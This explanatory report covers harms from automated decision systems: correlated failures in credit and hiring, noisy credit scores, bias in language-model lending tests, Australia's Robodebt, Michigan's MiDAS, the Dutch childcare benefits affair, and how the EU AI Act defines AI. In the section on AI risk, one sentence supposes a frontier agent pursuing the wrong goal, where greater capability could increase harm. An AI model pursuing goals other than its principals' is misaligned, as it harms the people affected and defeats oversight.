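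*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. In the example of the five lenders, the shared record gives 0.05 ÷ 0.05⁵, or 160,000. In the paper's experiments on three standard fairness datasets, models trained on shared data reliably failed the same people more often. When the models instead shared an underlying general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how the developers had adapted it.

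The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and the vendor reused the results for up to 330 days, much as a credit bureau reuses a file. Based on its models, the vendor advised against 41.8% of applications on average. If those recommendations had been independent, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten jobs would have received a negative recommendation every time, but about one in 25 did.

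Some of that gap may come from who applies for ten jobs and which jobs they choose. To check, the researchers ran every applicant through every model and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one. But an applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and found that the share rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Neither dataset shows which applicants would have done the job well, so the comparison can't show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

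Using language models from different companies may restore less variety than expected, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and used it to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. However, all the firms had the same vacancy, so some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for it.

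In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested when in a model's development this agreement arises. They had ten models choose between pairs of invented job applicants before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Post-training made the models better at judging qualifications, which accounts for much of the agreement. It also made them less likely to choose older applicants, and the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age. A lender or employer that tests only its own model would not see that other models reject the same applicants.

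### False, noisy and biased

A score can be wrong because an entry is false, because the file contains too little information, or because the formula systematically underrates some people. Each problem needs a different repair. Correcting false entries, for example, does nothing for a young borrower whose accurate file lists only one credit card.

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) describes a score as s = θ + u, where θ is the person's true risk and u is the error. A score is noisy if u varies widely from person to person. It is biased against a group if, on average, u makes its members look riskier than they are. A false default adds a large error to one person's score, even if the formula is unbiased and usually precise.

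Noise raises some scores and lowers others, but it can also hurt applicants whose scores are right, because a sensible lender gives less weight to a noisy score and relies more on the average for similar applicants. Suppose the average applicant deserves a score of 600, and one woman deserves and gets 700. A lender who gives her score a weight of 80% will estimate 680. If thin files make the score less reliable, so that it deserves a weight of only 50%, the estimate falls to 650. With a cut-off at 660, the lender refuses her the loan, although nothing in her file is false and her score is exactly right.

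To find out who has noisy scores, Blattner and Nelson linked the 2009–2017 TransUnion credit files of 50 million anonymised people to marketing data and property records. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another loan, such as a credit card, within two years. They then measured how well each applicant's VantageScore, a widely used credit score, had predicted this.

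The main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. In a separate economic model of mortgage lending, the typical error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

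Thin files were an important cause of the accuracy gaps. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the contents of files, including past defaults and types of loan, explained 46% to 53% of the gaps. Blattner and Nelson also tried to close the gaps by training new models on nearly 365,000 applicants, fitting separate models to each group, and giving small groups more weight. None of this made much difference, which suggests that the problem is mostly in the data. Adding records of payday loans did not help either.

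According to their simulations, equally precise scores would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. That estimate depends on their model's assumptions, and they had to infer race from names and addresses. Still, the simulation points to a problem that correcting errors cannot fix. People with thin files get fewer loans, so they have fewer chances to build the record that would make their scores more accurate.

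Two Massachusetts cases concerned scores that were allegedly biased even when the underlying records were accurate. In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and good references, was turned down for an apartment after the tenant-screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. She and other renters sued in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, arguing that the score counted credit history and unrelated debts but ignored the voucher, under which a public agency pays much of the rent. They said this hurt Black and Hispanic renters in particular. In 2024 SafeRent agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score.

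In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A graduate who had never missed a payment could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. Earnest also allegedly rejected some applicants automatically because of their immigration status. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the scores were discriminatory. A dispute with a credit bureau would not have helped in either case.

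### New data and language models

Machine learning lets lenders use far more information than a scorecard can hold. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Hiller and Jones, 2022) lists social media activity, college grades and even the time of day someone applies. Such data could help people with little credit history, but it also introduces new errors that correcting a credit report does not fix.

More complex models are harder to explain. A lender using a scorecard can list the features that took the most points off an applicant's score, but in a model that combines hundreds of features, the effect of one late payment may depend on all the others. Some developers try to get the advantages of both. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) starts from an ordinary logistic scorecard, which preserves the breakdown that regulators expect, and trains a second model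 on what the scorecard misses.

Traditional scorecards remain widely used in 2026, according to Poretschkin. One reason may be that more automation does not always improve predictions much. Poretschkin built two scorecards, and the one with features and bins chosen largely by software had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.850 for the one designed by hand. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, write that language models are not standard as standalone credit models and typically predict worse than established methods on tabular data.

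Firms are starting to use language models for lending tasks surrounding the credit score. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), which came out of an internship at the Austrian lender Erste Bank, describes software that checks applications against the bank's lending rules. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some firms now use AI agents to assist mortgage officers. It tested language models on synthetic mortgage files designed to include many unusual cases. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed items. The models also tended to associate non-English names with being foreign. A method for adjusting the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced this bias.

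An agent that misreads a document can enter false information into the lender's own system, even when the credit report is accurate. Checking the report would not reveal the error.

Experiments on whether language models discriminate between loan applicants have produced conflicting results:

- Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. They found no racial gap in the approvals of Google's Gemma 3.
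- *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to set mortgage rates and stated the applicant's race outright. With little other information, the quoted rates differed by race in 51% of cases in one test. The differences were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial details.
- Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate identical applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones on average, women 0.53 higher than men, and people with degrees 1.54 higher than those without.

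The studies signalled race in different ways and asked for different outputs, so they don't directly contradict one another. The differences Chupilkin found are also small. White men without degrees averaged 75.9 and Black women with degrees 78.8, a gap that would matter only to applicants close to a cut-off. Results also varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 5 rating Black loan applicants lower than white ones. So a bank cannot assume that a result for one model, or one way of wording the question, holds for its own system.

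### Is the human alternative better?

Before automated scoring, loan officers judged applications themselves, and their mistakes were often worse. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared manual decisions with those of software from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. It found that the software predicted default more accurately, which led to more approvals, especially for groups that lenders had underserved. Freddie Mac had an interest in that conclusion, since it supplied the software. But an independent study, *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie and colleagues, 2021), found that staff at a British high-cost lender were biased against immigrants and older applicants, apparently because the company judged its staff on short-term results.

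However, automation has not removed unequal treatment. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk to the lender. The gap was about as large at online lenders as at other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but smaller at online lenders for some government-insured loans.

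A scoring system that is more accurate on average can also leave more people refused by every lender. Suppose that 10,000 good applicants each try five lenders. If human officers wrongly refuse 8% of them, independently, they make 4,000 wrong refusals, but probably nobody is refused by all five. If the lenders share a scoring system that wrongly refuses only 5%, they make 2,500 wrong refusals, but all five refuse the same 500 people. The scoring system makes most applicants better off but leaves those 500 much worse off.

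The example overstates the advantage of human officers, because they read credit reports too, and a false default would mislead many of them in the same way. Their advantage is that they can consider evidence from outside the file. A loan officer could have read the letter that cleared Sheppard of the student loan. That helps only if the lender lets its officers overrule the score.

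## How automated benefit systems produced false debts

Unlike a credit bureau, which passes on debts that other organisations report, a benefits agency can create a debt itself by deciding that it has overpaid someone. It can then take the money from the person's wages, tax refund or next payment. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used automated systems to do this to tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Inquiries and lawsuits later revealed in unusual detail how those systems worked.

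### Robodebt and income averaging

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less benefit they get. The tax office holds the total that an employer paid someone over a period of up to a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used software to compare the reported earnings with this total. If they differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from those amounts. This method is usually called income averaging.

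Suppose that someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Assume that the benefit rules ignore the first A$100 of earnings per fortnight and take away 50 cents for every dollar above that. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the calculation is

averaged income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

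supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 per fortnight

false debt = 450 × 13 = A$5,850.

The person owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the demand would come to A$6,435.

Someone who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming benefits for 13 of them, would have the same A$26,000 total in tax office records but really would owe A$5,850. The annual total alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If the employer in the first example had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have averaged the pay over the 13 working fortnights and found no overpayment, but employers only had to report the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely among people without standard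 full-time jobs. They are especially unlikely among students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful as the government had used it. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, also describes ordinary software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

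### How the burden of proof moved

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact pay details. The department had to find evidence of a debt before demanding money.

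Under Robodebt, the mismatch was enough to raise a debt unless the person could disprove it. People had to go online and account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since closed. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to make people use the website.

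Many letters went to old addresses because the recipients had stopped claiming benefits years before. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department therefore had good reason to expect that most people would not answer, and under its rules it used averaging when they did not.

Answering the letter did not always prevent a false debt. It asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings, and many did so because the total was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see where it had gone wrong. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's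 finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

### Warnings, findings and settlements

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a benefit depends on what the person actually earned in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the Act. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that how income was assessed would not change.

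Outside checks did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, asked whether averaging was legal. Officials supplied a new in-house opinion that it was and gave a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the debts were accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited that report when people questioned the scheme.

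Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals, ruled in a number of cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, and it did not appeal the rulings to a higher level of the tribunal. The lower-level rulings were unpublished, so other claimants could not easily use them. The government stopped using averages as the sole proof of a debt in November 2019, after two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averages could not support such debts.

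The commission's overview called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the latter's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials at the other department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, among them Scott Morrison, who had approved the plan's development as a minister and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

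In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised refunds in 2020 and paid another A$112 million under a 2021 settlement.

The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. The claimants would have had to prove that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. No judge has ruled on that claim, because the case ended in a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid false debts can generally choose between a fixed payment of A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which can award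 up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Where a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, partners and others close to that person can also claim if they became mentally ill as a result. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual ones.

The 433,000 people all had unlawful debts, but some had misreported their income and would have owed something if an official had checked their payslips. It is hard to say how many, because the department raised the debts without that evidence.

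### MiDAS and fraud by default

Michigan's system went a step further, because it accused people of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Until August 2015, software could handle most of a case with nobody looking at it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the steps:

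1. The software compared a claimant's records with employers' records and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no reply came, it recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant had denied giving false information on purpose.
4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
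5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could also take money from wages.

The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Fraud requires intent, which the program had no way to establish. One question, which appears in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), asked why claimants had thought they were entitled to benefits. The possible answers included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings", either of which an honest claimant could have ticked.

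Michigan averaged income too. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims $300 a week for the other seven. Spread over the whole quarter, her pay comes to $500 a week. If that is enough to rule out any benefit, she appears to have hidden wages in each of the seven weeks she claimed. The agency would demand that she repay the $2,100 in benefits and pay a penalty of $8,400, even though she reported everything correctly.

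The federal Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed cases in which staff had been involved, averaging accounted for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, collected benefits in 2013. Her former employer claimed that she had quit voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, but she was no longer claiming and did not answer. A year later it found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a $28,380 penalty. She learned the full amount from her credit report. She later filed for bankruptcy, and the agency tried to stop the court from cancelling the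 debt. Cahoo admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails and had not read the letters in her online account, which may explain why she did not answer but doesn't show that she intended to defraud anyone.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the state's first review. The state re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and rejected 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

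The state's final review covered far more cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and an investigator had then worked on, for a total of about 44,000 reversals. The review excluded 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

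These figures measure wrong findings of fraud. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The fraud label still mattered, because a fourfold penalty turns a $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 debt.

Some errors had a simpler technical cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a major fault in how the system imported data, so it often accused people without all the relevant information.

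Michigan said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action, *Bauserman*, led to a further $20 million settlement, which the court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, puts the number of people sharing it at more than 3,000. The system had wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people. The settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

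Suing individual officials proved harder. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a claim against several agency staff go ahead. But in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, it ruled for the last two supervisors still being sued. Evidence showed that the agency had sent each of the four remaining plaintiffs notices, with a chance to appeal, months or years before the state took any money, although one plaintiff's notices went to an old address. The judges held that no clearly established law made this procedure unconstitutional, but did not decide whether it was.

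Workers soon sued the agency in a similar dispute over debts from the COVID-19 pandemic, because it had ordered them to repay benefits before dealing with their protests and appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for them, and a judge approved the final settlement in May 2025. The agency says in *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) that the case led it to adopt clearer instructions and better technology. Collecting a disputed debt before checking it harms even people who owe the money, and people who owe nothing may have missed rent by the time the state checks.

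### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the Dutch system used software that learned from past applications instead of following fixed rules, and officials reviewed the cases it selected. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model the tax authority used to score applications for the benefit by how likely they were to be incorrect. A high score led to a manual review, so the model itself did not decide whether a parent owed money.

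The model's indicators included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality and, according to a letter from the Dutch government, the age of the applicant's citizen service number. Immigrants usually get this number when they arrive, so a recent one can act as a proxy for foreign origin. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality, both in the model and to look for organised fraud, was discriminatory and had no objective justification. The Dutch government told parliament that managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet European privacy law. The managers did not finish the required assessment of its privacy risks until March 2021.

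A model like this can harm a group even if every reviewer is fair. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents each have paperwork errors in 10% of their applications. If the model sends a random 30% of the first group and a random 10% of the second for review, reviewers will find about 300 errors in the first and 100 in the second. If developers then train a new model on those results and count every unreviewed application as correct, they will conclude that the first group is three times as risky.

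Errors had severe consequences because of how the authority and the courts applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and for years those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose that childcare costs €12,000, the benefit is €10,000, and a mother who should have paid €2,000 can prove only €1,800. A proportionate reduction would cost her about €167, but under the all-or-nothing rule she would have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this practice until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate reduction.

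A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair on January 15, 2021, but stayed on as a caretaker, and Rutte also led the next government.

About 69,500 parents applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to the Dutch government's progress report. Officials had assessed nearly all the applications by the end of 2025. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament that about 60% had received exactly that and that the average was about €40,400. Total payments had passed €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected, because officials also pursued suspected fraud by other means.

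Some parents are still waiting for compensation for additional losses, and the Dutch government aims to finish by the end of 2027. By mid-2026, the government was also answering questions about newspaper reports that some parents had been overpaid, according to one of its letters. A flat minimum payment makes some overpayment likely, but it also spares parents from documenting every small loss from a decade ago.

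### Software or policy?

Many critics blame these failures mainly on policy and judgement and give the software a minor role. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed people's poor judgement about what machines could do rather than the machine itself. The table separates the roles of policy, judgement and software.

| System | What the software did | What law or officials decided | Who checked individual cases |
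|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged pay and raised debts | An average counted as proof unless the claimant disproved it | Nobody, in the online phase, before the debt notice went out |
| MiDAS | Flagged mismatches, recorded fraud and started collection | Silence counted as intent, and the penalty could be four times the benefit | Nobody in about two-thirds of the cases in the final review |
| Dutch risk model | Selected applications for review | Nationality was a risk indicator, and small errors could cost a whole year's benefit | An official, after the model had selected the case |

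Robodebt is good evidence for the critics' view. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a version in which staff handled the cases but could still raise a debt from tax data if the person did not respond. Bug-free software would have made the same false demands, because averaging was part of the design. In the Netherlands, even a perfectly fair selection method would have exposed parents to the all-or-nothing rule.

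A consulting firm had suggested to Michigan's officials that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. The agency, which controlled the decision rules, instead let the software make decisions without that review. The Sixth Circuit replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" when officials tried to deflect blame for the results.

But the software also contributed to the harm, partly by making bad rules cheap to apply. Australia's compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and by late 2016 the automated system was sending 20,000 notices a week. The promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the government could hardly have afforded the old checks at that scale.

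Automation also removed people who might have refused to apply a harsh rule. The consultants who recommended human review in Michigan also complained that staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. The consultants wanted the agency to change that culture. The reversal rates of 85% without staff and 44% with them fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. Even 44% is a very high error rate. The court found that staff could use the same decision trees as the software, and a reviewer who has to follow the same rule will often make the same mistake.

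The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended reforms aimed at both problems. It said agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also said the government should consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. Anyone who had seen the averaging rule could have found the flaw with basic arithmetic. Publishing the rule would have done less to stop officials who already knew of the legal problem from hiding it.

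Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that such reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. Carney is a legal scholar and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had influenced a ruling against it. Later problems with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system for penalising jobseekers who miss compulsory activities, support his argument. The Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* reports that a review by the consulting firm Deloitte found widespread legal and technical failures in how the employment department ran the penalties. The centre, which campaigns against the penalties, says that payments were still being stopped during the investigations.

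## Whether these harms fall under the term AI risk

Robodebt produced false debts with a division that anyone could do on paper, while the Dutch tax authority scored parents with a model that had learned from earlier applications. Whether either belongs under "AI risk" depends on how one sorts harms. People who use the term rely on at least four tests:

- Technique: does the software learn or infer, or does it only follow rules that people wrote?
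- Severity: does it hurt individuals, or could it ruin a civilisation?
- Time: is the harm happening now, or might it happen later?
- Source: does the harm come from careless use of simple software, or from what the system itself is capable of?

Grouping the cases by technique puts the Dutch model with a frontier AI agent, meaning a highly capable system that plans and acts on its own, and leaves Robodebt separate. Grouping them by severity separates the agent from the other two. Grouping them by time puts Robodebt and the Dutch model together with any damage that agents have already done.

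One way to apply the test of source is to ask what would happen if the software were better at its job. Checking birth dates would have prevented most of TransUnion's false terrorist alerts, so a better system would have done less harm. But if an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, making it more capable may increase the harm it does.

### What European law counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", so it defines the term. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements. An AI system runs on machines, works with some degree of autonomy, may keep learning after its release, and has explicit or implicit objectives. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence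 physical or virtual surroundings.

Ordinary software can meet most of these conditions, so whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on the word "infers". The Commission takes it to refer mainly to how developers build a system, either by having it learn from data or by encoding expert knowledge from which it reasons, as in early programs for medical diagnosis.

The guidelines exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. They also exclude "basic data processing", such as filtering a database or calculating an average from a survey, and simple predictors, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

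Robodebt calculated an average under a rule written by people, so it almost certainly falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act would therefore not cover a European agency's copy of Robodebt, even though it treats AI systems used for the same purpose as high-risk. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act's high-risk uses include AI systems with which public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

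TransUnion's name check probably doesn't count as AI either, since it compared two fields by a fixed rule. This is slightly uncertain because the Commission lists "matching" among the operations that knowledge-based AI can use. A bureau that replaced the rule with a trained matching model would clearly be using AI, even if the new model made fewer mistakes.

### The passage on logistic regression

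Credit scoring is harder to classify because many scorecards use logistic regression. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission says "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

Read literally, this excludes software that speeds up a regression, but not the regression itself. The Commission's examples fit that reading. One is a learned model that speeds up a physics simulation of the weather, and another helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth. A credit scorecard is the product of a regression and doesn't speed one up. Paragraph 45 also supports the literal reading, because it contrasts changes that improve computing performance with changes to a system's "decision making models".

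But "those models" could also mean the regressions. The Commission adds that many years of established use may indicate basic data processing, and lenders have used scorecards for decades. Another paragraph excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can match. Its examples are all averages or similarly trivial predictors, which give everyone the same forecast, whereas a scorecard ranks people. A bank's lawyer could still use these passages to argue that scorecards are excluded.

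The definition matters a great deal because the Act lists as high-risk those AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. If every logistic regression fell outside the definition, the list would miss much of the industry it seems to be aimed at. That is a good reason to prefer the literal reading, but not a conclusive one, since credit scores built with more complex methods would still be covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

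The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, objected to the guidelines when the Commission first published them in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression is within the Act whenever it helps to decide about people, because it then shapes a decision-making model. It calls the argument from years of use "bizarre". The group also points out that the guidelines contradict the Act. A recital describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe models that can infer without going beyond it.

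The objection to using age as a test seems right. The Commission's best defence is that people understand the failures of an old method better, but that would justify lighter rules for the method, not a claim that it isn't AI. The final guidelines, dated July 2025, kept the sentences ICCL had criticised.

### Two scorecards that treat borrowers alike

Poretschkin offers a more orderly way to draw the line, by asking how much of a system's structure comes from data:

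| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A rule that people wrote |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression on features that people chose |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made structures to use | Software that picks the features |
| 3 | The structure itself | A decision tree |
| 4 | The features in which the system represents its inputs | A neural network or large language model |

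Level 0 is not AI under the Act, and Levels 3 and 4 have the capacity to infer. The status of Levels 1 and 2 is unclear. A system takes the level of its most data-driven part, so classifying a scorecard requires examining how developers built all of it, not just the final formula.

Whether a scorecard counts as AI can make little difference to a borrower, as Poretschkin's two scorecards show. The Level 3 scorecard, which software largely built, is AI, but the Level 1 scorecard, designed by hand, may not be. A false report of a 90-day delay lowers the borrower's score by 42 points on the first and 41 on the second.

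Poretschkin also found that human intervention late in the process can change the level. A scorecard stays at Level 3 if an expert merges two similar bins, but not if the expert discards the software's boundaries and sets new ones. A lender might therefore escape the Act by redrawing its bins by hand, without making its decisions any more accurate.

Lenders still struggle with this preliminary question. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it is often harder for financial firms to decide whether a system is AI at all than whether its use is high-risk.

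### Which AI systems count as high-risk

Once a system counts as AI, whether it is classified as high-risk depends more on its purpose than its technique. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a credit-scoring system off the high-risk list just by adding a human reviewer. The category includes scores that a credit agency produces and a lender or landlord uses. It excludes software that only sets a loan's price, even if it uses a credit score from another system.

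It also leaves out systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if a lender later uses their output to assess creditworthiness. The Commission lists a fraud model trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, but because of its purpose the model does not count as high-risk under the credit-scoring heading. An honest applicant whom it flags may still lose a loan, just like one with a low score.

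General-purpose models raise a further problem, because the same model can write a poem or assess a mortgage. According to DLA Piper, the draft would treat high-risk uses as among a model's purposes if the provider markets it for almost any task, unless all the provider's materials clearly exclude those uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough. The Commission would also assess linked agents as one system if together they shape a decision, so a lender could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

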